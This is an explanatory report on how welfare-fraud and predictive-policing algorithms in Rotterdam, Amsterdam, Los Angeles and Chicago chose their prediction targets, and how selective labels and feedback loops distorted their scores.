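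The auditors found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The 2017 pilot was a partial exception because it compared high scorers with a random group, but its samples were too small to compare the model reliably with the city's earlier selection methods.

Rotterdam accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. Answering questions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the national government relayed the city's position that it did check whether variables were useful and non-discriminatory, but needed to document those checks better. A later audit was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

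Better documentation would not have changed what the model predicted. FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, went further in a letter to the city council days after the audit. They asked the city to stop profiling welfare recipients for fraud and to help recipients meet their paperwork requirements. Their proposal treats error as the main problem and would give the city a reason to record error and fraud separately.

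### Two ways to test the scores

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years negotiating for access to the Rotterdam system. The city released the code and the finished model but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of the data instead, and the journalists discovered that the files behind the charts contained the training records, without names or addresses. The data covered 12,707 people, according to WIRED, but did not include the "yes fraud" and "no fraud" labels.

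The journalists ran two tests. In both, they counted a person as flagged if the score fell in the top 10%. Let d = 1 mean that the model flags someone, and let G show which of two groups the person belongs to, such as women or men. The first test compares the groups as they are, and it finds no gap when:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

A gap here may come from other differences between the groups. If women on welfare were younger than men, for instance, their youth could explain higher scores. For the second test, the journalists made copies of all the records and changed a single trait. In one copy everyone was a man, and in the other everyone was a woman. They then compared the two sets of scores, which isolates the effect of the changed trait. With C standing for all the other characteristics, there is no gap when:

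P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

| Trait | Gap in the actual records | Gap when only this trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language | People who had not passed the language requirement were almost twice as likely to be flagged | With poor Dutch on all the proficiency inputs, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as with good Dutch |
| Age | Scores fell as age rose | Age alone moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559 |
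| Parenthood | Parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data | Having one child raised the share flagged to 1.09 times the normal level |
| Sex | Women's average score was 0.01 higher | Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher |

The two tests can give different impressions. Parents had much higher scores than other people, but having a child explained only a small part of the difference. The rest came from circumstances that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For women, the difference in scores was smaller than the effect of sex, because other characteristics partly hid that effect. A city that ran only the first test would have underestimated how much the model relied on a recipient's sex, while running only the second would have missed most of the gap between parents and other people.

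About 20 inputs concerned language, and Lighthouse Reports cites a finding by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that selecting people as high-risk on this basis is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam's merged label counted mistakes as fraud, and people who read Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on Dutch forms. Julia Dressel, who studies algorithms in criminal justice, told WIRED that the model learned from honest mistakes to link poor Dutch with a tendency to commit fraud. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the city could check it without the labels and the reasons behind them.

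### How ordinary traits added up

WIRED also changed several traits together, starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranked 16,815th among 30,000 recipients, where a higher number meant a higher risk and an investigation became likely above 27,000. Changing the man to a woman added 4,542 places, giving her two children added 2,134, and making her single after a long relationship added 3,267. These changes brought the rank to 26,758. Trouble paying bills added another 1,959 places and raised it to 28,717, above the cutoff.

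A second profile started from the same man. Speaking Arabic instead of Dutch moved him up 3,396 places, and sharing a home in a mostly migrant neighborhood moved him up 5,245. When a caseworker doubted that he would find a job, he rose another 3,290 places to 28,746. None of these facts is evidence of cheating. The size of each rise depends on the order of the changes, because the answer to one question in a decision tree determines which questions come next.

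Lighthouse Reports then combined the two profiles. When it altered a copy of the data to make everyone a migrant mother, more than 26% of people scored above the cutoff, over five times the share when it made everyone a single Dutch man.

Critics argue that officials could have foreseen much of this. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the list of inputs already reflected old assumptions in Dutch welfare policy about single mothers and migrants. It recommends examining such categories and their history before a system goes into use. This simple check needs no access to the model, and it would have drawn attention to the inputs on language, household and past partners. But a list of inputs does not show how much each one matters. Lighthouse Reports found that being single, which looks like an obvious warning sign, had little effect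 on the score, while the length of a person's current or last relationship made a clear difference.

### What score gaps leave open

A difference in scores does not prove that a model is wrong, because an accurate model will give younger recipients higher scores if they break the rules more often. To test this, the journalists needed to know whom investigators had found in violation, but Rotterdam refused to disclose it, so they could not compare error rates between men and women or check whether people with the same score went on to have violations equally often.

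The labels alone would not have shown whether people with poor Dutch committed more fraud. A higher rate of "yes fraud" in that group could also result from more mistakes or more past investigations. Separating fraud from mistakes would require the reason for each decision, which the labels did not include.

Another limit is that some of the copied records described people who hardly exist, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The training sample also did not represent Rotterdam's recipients well. This affected the cutoff the journalists used, but other cutoffs gave similar results. When the journalists repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones, most findings held, including the effect of changing sex alone, but in the plain comparison men became slightly more likely to be flagged than women. The results apply to the model of 2020 and 2021, although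 70% of the variables had been in use since 2017 and 2018.

Rotterdam did not dispute the main findings. It said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It also said no such model could ever be entirely free of bias. The city had come to see the Dutch language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It said it was designing a replacement that would be as transparent as possible and easy to explain.

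Removing language inputs would eliminate one way the model flags people who are likely to make errors. But as long as the label counted errors as fraud, the model could still flag them using any other input associated with difficulty in filling in forms.

### Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and avoided several of Rotterdam's choices. It scored new applications, so staff could catch mistakes before the city paid out money it would later reclaim. The city says in its Algorithm Register entry that it wanted to keep residents from building up debts and spare people entitled to benefits an unnecessary investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites internal projections that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

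The model had only 15 inputs, among them a person's assets, income, addresses, housing situation and earlier benefits. Its designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

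Smart Check's proxy target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Before Smart Check, a caseworker judged this when reading the application and sent doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for Amsterdam says the model was designed to replicate this first screening. The city admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. A model that matched caseworkers perfectly would therefore repeat their biases. Critics make the same objection to Allegheny's placement target.

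This target fits poorly with the city's written aims of investigating fewer applicants and rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. Suppose caseworkers send 70 of every 1,000 applications for investigation, and the city rejects 20 of the 70. A model that copied their judgment perfectly would also select 70 and lead to 20 rejections, so it would meet neither aim. To get the same 20 rejections from 50 investigations, the model would have to leave out 20 applications that caseworkers would have sent on, and all 20 would count as errors against the training labels.

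The Pulitzer Center's account also allows a more favorable view. According to it, the developers used the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations, which suggests that the label drew on what investigators found as well as on a caseworker's first impression. City figures show that more than half of the investigations of applications uncovered no wrongdoing, so a model that recognized those cases in advance could reduce the number of investigations. Even a model trained on first impressions might do better than the average caseworker, because combining many people's judgments evens out individual quirks, though not mistakes that most of them share.

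But instead of rejecting an application when an investigation finds something, the city might grant a smaller benefit or ask the applicant to correct the paperwork. Like Rotterdam's label, "investigation-worthy" could cover both an attempt to cheat and a form with a missing page. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the use of an algorithm disproportionate. The city could reply that it was looking for incorrect applications, which are more common than fraudulent ones, but that reply is fair only if the city treats the people it finds as having made a mistake.

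Predicting rejections would have matched one of the aims more closely, and the city records a decision on every application. But caseworkers grant many applications without a thorough check, and would have rejected some of them if they had looked more closely. They may also reject an eligible person who fails to send a document in time, and a model trained on such cases would direct investigators toward people who struggle with paperwork. Amsterdam could have recorded the reason for each rejection and trained the model to predict only rejections of applicants who did not qualify.

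Neither city trained its model to find people who were getting too little. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would need different labels, since the city has no application or decision on record for people who never apply. The city could create these labels by contacting a random sample of low-income residents and checking what they were entitled to.

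## Choosing what to predict in policing

Police can choose from a wider range of records than the agencies described so far. Rotterdam's labels came from its own investigators, and Allegheny County helps bring about the placements it predicts. But police learn of many burglaries from victims' calls, so a designer can pick a target that officers did little to create. The same database also holds drug offenses that officers found by searching people, and arrests that depended on whom detectives suspected. A model that predicts "crime" may have been trained on any mixture of these.

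### Four kinds of crime record

A police force usually wants to reduce crime, or serious harm from crime, whether or not anyone reports it. Four kinds of recorded event can stand in for that outcome. The reporting rates in the table are US federal figures for 2020, cited by The Markup.

| Recorded event | Who creates the record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crime reported by the public | A victim or witness, and the officer who writes up the report | About 60% of violent crimes and more than two-thirds of property crimes |
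| Incident discovered by an officer | An officer on patrol | Offenses in places where no officer is looking |
| Arrest | An officer who settles on a suspect | Offenders whom police never catch, while it includes some innocent people |
| Victimization | The victim, or a hospital if the injury is serious | Who did it, and most harm that victims keep to themselves |

The incidents that officers discover depend as much on what the officers do as on what crimes occur. The Markup found that police in Homewood, Alabama, arrested Black people for cannabis possession at 50 times the rate for white people, although people of all races use drugs at similar rates, according to a national survey.

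Arrests are a poor measure of even very serious crimes. In Chicago in the first half of the 2010s, police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings, according to Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. A model that predicts arrests for shootings learns from this small minority of cases. Nobody can check how well these cases represent the rest, because the other shooters are unknown.

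Gunshot victims are much easier to count because most of them need treatment, and Illinois law requires healthcare providers to report firearm injuries to the police. Surveys of jail inmates have found that almost all of those with past gunshot wounds had sought medical care. But victims of burglary or minor assault are usually recorded only if they call the police, so those records have the same gaps as any other public report.

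### How PredPol ranked places

PredPol's software forecast where crime would occur, using only crime records. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a version tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded the company. The model comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary similarly makes another burglary on the same block more likely.

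The software works in four steps:

1. It divides the police district into square cells of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block.
2. Each day at 4 a.m., it uses the previous 365 days of recorded crimes to estimate a background rate for every cell.
3. It adds a temporary increase for each past crime in the cell, which shrinks as time passes.
4. It ranks the cells and puts the top 20 on a map, which officers receive at the start of a shift.

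The second and third steps give each cell an *intensity*, or expected number of crimes per day:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the intensity of cell n at time t, and μₙ is the cell's background rate. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the cell, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime directly sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades.

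Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and had burglaries 1, 5 and 20 days ago. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day, so that the effect of each burglary halves about every seven days. (These numbers are invented.) The three burglaries add 0.018, 0.012 and 0.003 to the background rate, giving an intensity of 0.053. A second cell has had no recent crime but has a background rate of 0.05, so it ranks just below the first. If nothing more happens in either cell for a week, the first cell's intensity falls to 0.036 and the second ranks higher.

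The software has to estimate which crimes set off others. It starts with initial values for μ, θ and ω and uses them to split each past crime between the two causes. If a fourth burglary happened now in the first cell, the software would attribute 0.02/0.053, or 38%, of it to the background rate and 62% to the earlier burglaries. It then adds up the background shares in each cell and divides by the number of days to get a new μ. It updates θ and ω in a similar way and repeats the process until the values settle.

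The formula uses police records of crimes on each block and no other information about the block, such as residents' race or income. Although the list could change completely each day, in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles 97% of the model's boxes reappeared the following day and 62% were still on the map after 30 days. Crime analysts who drew up their own lists kept only 3% of their boxes that long. The background rate therefore seems to have influenced the list more than recent crimes did, and any lasting distortion in the records would keep officers returning to the same blocks.

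Even with perfect records, the model's target would differ from what a police chief wants. In Los Angeles it gave burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles equal weight, although the researchers estimate that a car theft costs society $11,398 and a theft from a vehicle $3,812. They also note that their method fits the whole map, while police use only the top 20 cells, and suggest training future models on the share of crime that falls in those cells. Like most risk scores, the model ranks places by expected crime, which may not match how much crime a patrol would prevent there.

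### The 2021 audit of PredPol's forecasts

PredPol did not publish its forecasts, but a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to cloud storage that the company had left open to anyone. Journalists from Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded more than seven million forecasts from 2018 to 2021. They excluded forecasts for foreign and private clients, for agencies with less than six months of data, and for dates when an agency was not using the software. That left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties.

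The journalists counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents. They compared the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts, and the 5% with the fewest, with the jurisdiction as a whole. The table shows how many of the 38 jurisdictions had a higher share of a given demographic group in those block groups than overall. The journalists treat these counts as minimums because census estimates for small areas are uncertain.

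| Residents | Higher share where forecasts were most common | Higher share where forecasts were rarest |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

On average, the Black share of residents was 28% higher in the most-targeted block groups than in the whole jurisdiction, and the white share was 17% lower. In 27 jurisdictions, these block groups also had a disproportionate share of households earning less than $45,000. The software predicted crimes in some places almost constantly. At Buena Vista, a 111-unit low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, it predicted 2,900 crimes in 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away.

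The pattern was weak in a typical jurisdiction, where the correlation between a block group's forecasts and its Black share of residents was 0.16. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend, including Farmers Branch, Texas, where many forecasts fell on parking lots and businesses in affluent white neighborhoods. However, the main analysis may have understated the disparity, because block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes. When the journalists looked more closely at 135 block groups with stable populations, the most-targeted block usually had more Black or Latino residents than the median block nearby.

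Almost every police department refused to disclose whether officers had gone to the boxes. The audit therefore shows where the software recommended patrols, but not what police did there.

### The company's defense

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that neighborhoods had more prediction boxes because their residents reported more crime. The software used crimes "reported to the police by the victims themselves", he said, and people are likely to report a burglary or a stolen car. If that is right, the software was sending officers to people who had asked for help, and spreading patrols more evenly would take protection away from them.

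The first problem is that victims did not supply all the data. Experts and police told The Markup that the automatic feed of crime reports included incidents recorded by officers. Elgin's deputy police chief said that incidents behind arrests at Buena Vista had gone into the algorithm along with emergency calls. Some of those arrests were for outstanding warrants and trespassing. Four agencies used the software to predict drug crimes, and Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts. MacDonald said the company told clients not to include offenses that have no clear victim and involve officers' discretion, but let clients make the final choice. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such advice. A 2016 simulation with data from Oakland, California, showed that drug records are an especially risky target for prediction.

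Victims also report crime at uneven rates. Federal surveys have repeatedly found that white victims are less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims. They also found that people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. Reported crime therefore tends to overstate the share of crime that affects poorer people.

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 crimes, and residents of the poorer one report 50 of them. If residents of the richer one report 12% less often, they report 44. Police records then show about 14% more crime in the poorer neighborhood, although both had the same amount. This difference in reporting is far too small to explain the gap in Elgin, where one area had nearly 19 times as many forecasts as the other. Real differences in crime, records made by officers, or both must explain much of that gap. But a ranked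 list can turn a small difference into a large one. If the police can patrol only one of the two neighborhoods, the one with 50 reports will get the patrol every day.

The defense is fairly convincing for a force that forecasts only burglaries and car thefts that victims report. The survey finding on race concerns violent crime, so it does not refute MacDonald's examples. The low reporting rate is for all property crime, including many petty thefts, which people have less reason to report than a stolen car. The defense fails for drug offenses and for any data in which the force has not separated crimes victims reported from those officers discovered.

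MacDonald also defended the company's decision not to change its algorithm. In a 2018 study, PredPol's founders calculated that in Indianapolis the software would have directed two to four times as much patrol at Latino residents as at white residents. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly, but its forecasts matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said that such a change would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. But the test measured accuracy against crime reports, so it cannot show how much of the lost accuracy concerned real crime rather than differences in reporting.

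Nearly every agency also merged different crimes into a single forecast. Grass Valley, California, combined assaults and weapons offenses with commercial burglaries and car accidents. MacDonald replied that different crimes can cluster in the same places. Research in Philadelphia found little overlap between their hot spots, and the RAND Corporation, a research organization, advised against combining crime types in a 2013 book. Officers also need to know whether they are being sent to a box to look for burglars or for traffic hazards.

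### How Chicago's list of likely victims became a list of suspects

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people instead of places. The first version predicted who would be killed. Homicides are well recorded, and police want to prevent them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation of the pilot, describes a model with only two inputs. One was the number of times police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The other was the number of indirect links to victims, through a shared associate. The model used five years of arrests and gave recent ones more weight. In March 2013, after a review by headquarters staff, the police department put 426 people on the list.

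Later versions had a broader target. They predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). With X again standing for the recorded facts about a person, such a score estimates:

P(party to violence | X) = P(victim | X) + P(offender | X) − P(both | X)

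Like Rotterdam's label, this target merges situations that call for different responses. A man with a 10% chance of being a victim and a 1% chance of being an offender gets the same score as a man with those risks reversed, although an outreach worker would want to find the first and a detective the second. The merged target also reintroduced the weakness of arrest data, because police can usually record an offender only when they have identified a suspect.

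There is a reasonable case for combining victims and offenders, because they are often the same people. *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (2020) describes a score designed to find future shooting victims, which identified 25.8% of them and 32.2% of future shooting suspects. A police officer who saw a list of likely victims as a list of possible shooters therefore had some basis for doing so. But this overlap is a pattern across groups, and most individuals on such a list will become neither a victim nor a shooter. Only three of the 426 people on Chicago's first list were killed in the following year.

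The department gave its commanders a list of names without saying what to do about them. Only one of 22 districts had a formal program of visiting people on the list to warn them of their risk, and a representative from a group that coordinates services for former offenders joined those visits. Elsewhere, commanders mostly told officers to visit people on the list or make contact when they noticed them. At some management meetings, senior officers suggested looking for ways to detain people on the list for longer. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, police looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The evaluation found that being on the list made someone more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

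From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. District commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for selecting people for a program of tougher prosecution. Under the "custom notification" program, officers visited people and offered them social services, but those people could also face harsher charges if they were arrested later. The score was based partly on how often a person had been a shooting victim, so being shot could contribute to a score that prosecutors later saw.

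The choice of whom to score encouraged the misunderstanding, because a list made up entirely of arrestees is easy to mistake for a list of criminals. The model covered everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, including for minor offenses, and 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. It left out gunshot victims with no arrest record, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or their associates, while the department's data identified 16.3% as gang members. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a 2024 presentation to the National Academies, Hollywood called the system largely a victim-prediction tool that became known as the "bad guy list".

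### Predicting victims in order to offer help

Heller and colleagues also used Chicago police records, but they predicted only who would be shot and proposed using the results to offer social services. A closely related model had already selected men for READI Chicago, an experimental program to prevent violence.

Their model draws on 1,411 facts about each person, including past arrests, past victimizations and the records of people involved in the same incidents. They trained it on earlier years and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot. This rate, 16.6%, is 106 times the rate for the whole city. The researchers estimate that a service that halved the risk for these 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

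The researchers then checked whether biased police data had distorted the predictions. Black residents appeared in the data four times as often as white residents, although each group makes up about a third of the city. If heavy policing had inflated Black people's risk scores, they would have been shot less often than predicted. But their predicted and actual rates were close at every level of risk. The model could use distorted arrest records without copying the distortion into its average predictions because it was trained to predict who would be shot, not who would be arrested.

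Even with a good target, the model left out many shooting victims because it scored only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimizations in the previous 50 months. These criteria included some victims who were not on Chicago's own list, but a third of the city's 4,244 shooting victims still had no score. The model covered 78% of Black male victims but no more than half of the victims in any other demographic group. A city that relied on it alone would offer less protection to women and to men of other races who were about to be shot, so the researchers recommend using other methods and data to find them.

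The model also predicts risk under existing conditions, not how much a service would help. Heller and colleagues agree that predicting benefit would be ideal, but argue that shootings are so rare that researchers must find a high-risk group before they can measure the effect of any service. A trial of a program that halves the risk would need 61% more participants if it recruited from the second-highest percentile of predicted risk instead of the highest.

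Of the 500 people at the top of the ranking, 417 were not shot. Offering those 417 a job or counseling would cost the city money but do little harm, while sending police to their homes would burden hundreds of wrongly flagged people. The researchers warn against using the predictions for law enforcement. But people with high scores are also more likely than others to be arrested for a shooting, so detectives would have the same reason to consult this list as they had in Chicago. A city that wants to use such a model for services would have to keep the scores out of police databases.

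### Targets in use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known American predictive policing systems have closed. Scoring individuals was already rare in the United States in 2024, when Hollywood described its operational presence as near zero. He named only two programs besides Chicago's. Los Angeles identified "chronic offenders" partly by counting their contacts with police, and the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on arrests and suspicions. Both programs relied on records that officers create. In Pasco, at least one in ten people on the list were minors, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation cited by The Markup. Forecasts of where crime will happen may have become harder to trace. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, predicted in 2021 that large technology companies would build them into broader police data products and stop calling them predictive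 policing.

At least 33 UK police forces have deployed predictive tools, according to a February 2025 Amnesty International report covered by Computer Weekly. Of these, 32 have forecast crime by place and 11 have used tools that focus on people. West Midlands Police has used maps to predict knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022, Amnesty International UK says. Serious violence is a relatively close measure of victimization. Knife crime is more ambiguous, because stabbings usually come to light through a victim, while police often discover knife carrying by searching people. A forecast that counts both will partly predict where officers search.

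The British government wants to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls in England and Wales, and to have an interactive map of crime hot spots by 2030, according to The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Many women never report violence by a partner, so a model trained on arrests or convictions to find these men would mainly identify those the police already know.

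The public cannot easily compare what British police systems predict. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cites an independent map of more than 70 police AI tools in England and Wales. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says the map is probably incomplete. The government has promised a national register. To be useful for judging forecasts, the register would need to list the exact recorded event each tool predicts and whether the public or the police usually create that record.

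Other police software may soon affect those records. In a February 2026 letter to another peer about the Crime and Policing Bill, the government whip Lord Katz listed examples of how police use AI. He said forces are testing systems that help classify crime reports, but he did not mention crime prediction. If a classification system changes which incidents count as burglary or serious violence, it will also change the labels for any model trained to predict them.

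## Checking how past investigations shaped the data

A welfare office that has defined fraud still knows who committed it only among the recipients it has checked. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in criminal courts. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so a model of missed court dates can learn only from defendants whom judges released. Such labels are called *selective*. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), but medical researchers had long known it as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they suspect are ill, they can misjudge how well a cheaper test works on everyone else.

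### What a model learns from partial records

Let V = 1 if an investigation of a person would find a violation, and S = 1 if the city did investigate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the recorded label as the product S × V, which is 0 both for people whom investigators cleared and for people whom nobody investigated. The city wants to know P(V = 1 | X), the probability of a violation given the recorded facts X. Its developers can build the training data in two ways, but neither is sure to give that probability.

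If they count everyone the city never investigated as a negative, the model estimates the chance of being investigated times the chance of a finding:

P(S = 1 and V = 1 | X) = P(S = 1 | X) × P(V = 1 | X, S = 1)

A model trained only on investigated cases estimates P(V = 1 | X, S = 1), the chance of a violation given the recorded facts X among people whom the old rules selected. This equals P(V = 1 | X) only if, among people with the same recorded facts, the city was just as likely to investigate those with a violation as those without one.

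In this invented example, a city has 1,000 welfare recipients in the north and 1,000 in the south. It investigated northerners at random and southerners only after a tip.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients with a violation | 200 | 200 |
| Investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Violations found | 80 | 60 |
| Estimated risk if the uninvestigated count as negatives | 8% | 6% |
| Estimated risk from investigated cases only | 20% | 60% |
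| True risk | 20% | 20% |

The two methods disagree even about which area is riskier. Using only investigated cases gives the right answer in the north because the city chose whom to investigate there at random. In the south, the tips contained information that was not in the files. Judging from the southern records alone, the rate there could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 900 unexamined people had a violation, to 96%, if all of them did.

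### Rotterdam's mixed sample

Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had chosen some of the people in its training data at random, others after anonymous tips, and others through themed checks of a whole category, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. The city also added cases that the model had selected, so each yearly version was trained partly on cases that earlier versions had selected.

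About half the cases in the training data were positive, compared with 21% in a random sample. This surplus need not have affected whom the city investigated, because Rotterdam selected people by rank. If the city had included too many violators but drawn them evenly from all kinds of violators, every score would have been too high, and a score of 0.5 would have meant a risk of about 21%, but the order of the scores would have stayed the same.

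Mixing cases selected by different methods could also bias the model. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical case in which tips uncover fraud more often than themed checks do, and women come to the city's attention more often through tips. The model would then associate women with fraud because of how the city had found them. The journalists could not measure any such effect because they did not know which cases were random. The city must have been able to identify the random cases at some point, since it knew their violation rate.

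Rotterdam's sample also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative one would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next, and the model gave young people high scores. Even if those 52 people had been a random sample of young recipients, a violation rate of 50% among them would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

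### Allegheny's investigated families

For Version 2 of its hotline tool, Allegheny County started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each for one child in one report. The developers trained and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in. They left out the other 36,410, as they had in Version 1, to keep the model from learning which children screeners had tended to screen out.

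But the county scores every child in a report, including children like those staff used to screen out. It therefore assumes that a screened-out child would have had the same chance of placement, if investigated, as a screened-in child with the same record. This may be untrue, because screeners hear details from callers that aren't in the record. Suppose two families have identical files, but one caller describes a toddler left alone at night and the other complains of a messy kitchen. If staff investigate only the family with the toddler, the model estimates risk from that family's outcome and assigns the same risk to both.

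Version 2 narrowed this gap by adding the type of allegation to the inputs, though calls of the same type can still differ in their details. The developers also measured accuracy on 13,577 screened-in records held back from training, so the area under the curve of 0.76 applies to families whom staff chose to investigate. It may be higher or lower for families whom they did not.

### How a feedback loop develops

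The distortion can grow when a model's output determines where officials look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), by Ensign and colleagues, represents this process with an urn of colored balls. In an example with two districts, Hill and Harbor, each district has its own color and each ball stands for one recorded crime. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that color and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same color. They add no ball for the other district that day, even if a crime occurs there.

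Suppose two districts, Hill and Harbor, have equal crime, and a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either. Hill starts with 51 recorded crimes and Harbor with 49. If the police follow a ranked list and always patrol the district with more records, they go to Hill every day. After 1,000 patrols, Hill has about 151 records and Harbor still has 49, so Hill appears to have three-quarters of the crime. The police can't correct this mistake because they never patrol Harbor, where they would discover crime at the same rate.

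Drawing from the urn is gentler, because it sends patrols in proportion to the records. With h records in Hill and k in Harbor, the expected number of new records per day is:

- Hill: 0.1 × h / (h + k)
- Harbor: 0.1 × k / (h + k)

New records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones, so on average the shares never move toward the true 50:50 split. In any one city, chance early discoveries push the shares one way or the other, and the shares then settle because each later record matters less. If Hill starts with 60 records and Harbor with 40, Hill usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of patrols. If each district starts with a single record, Hill's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

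Now suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in Hill and a 10% chance in Harbor. A fair division would give Hill 52% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that the urn eventually sends all of them there, because Hill's records grow slightly faster and attract more patrols, which add more records. But the shift is very slow. By a rough calculation, if each district starts with 50 records, Hill is receiving only about 61% of patrols after 121,000 of them. The result is therefore more useful for predicting which way the records drift than what a police chief would notice in a year. With a ranked list, whichever district is ahead gets every patrol from the first day.

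Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where patrols go. Suppose residents of each district report crimes as often as a patrol stationed there every day would discover them. With the same 11% and 10% rates, Hill's share of patrols then settles at about 54%, close to the fair figure. This partly supports PredPol's defense that it relied on victims' reports, but PredPol used a ranked list. Even if crime and reporting were equal in the two districts, sending every patrol to Hill would give it two-thirds of the records.

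Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some discoveries. The police keep a record with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. If Hill has an 80% chance of a patrol, they keep 20% of the crimes discovered in Hill and 80% of those in Harbor. The expected additions per day are then:

- Hill: 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.0176
- Harbor: 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.0160

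The ratio is 11 to 10, which matches the ratio of the true rates and doesn't depend on the chance of a patrol. The police could instead keep every record and count each one as 1 divided by the chance of the patrol that produced it, a method from survey statistics known as Horvitz–Thompson weighting. A discovery in Hill would count as 1/0.8, or 1.25 crimes, and one in Harbor as 1/0.2, or 5.

Both methods require every district to have a known, nonzero chance of a patrol. A map of the top 20 cells gives every other cell no chance of a directed patrol, so there are no discoveries in those cells to weight. The correction is meant only for crimes that officers discover, and applying it to victims' reports would add a new distortion. The urn model also holds crime rates fixed, although patrols may deter some crime.

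### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published formula on police records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey's findings on drug use to an artificial population with Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at fairly similar rates across the city. The police records for 2010, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

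The researchers then ran the formula for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that the records already overrepresented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Feedback did not cause this disparity, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a further simulation, the researchers increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the formula sent police. The predicted crime rate in the targeted cells then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so this simulation shows that a feedback loop can develop but not how fast one would in a real city.

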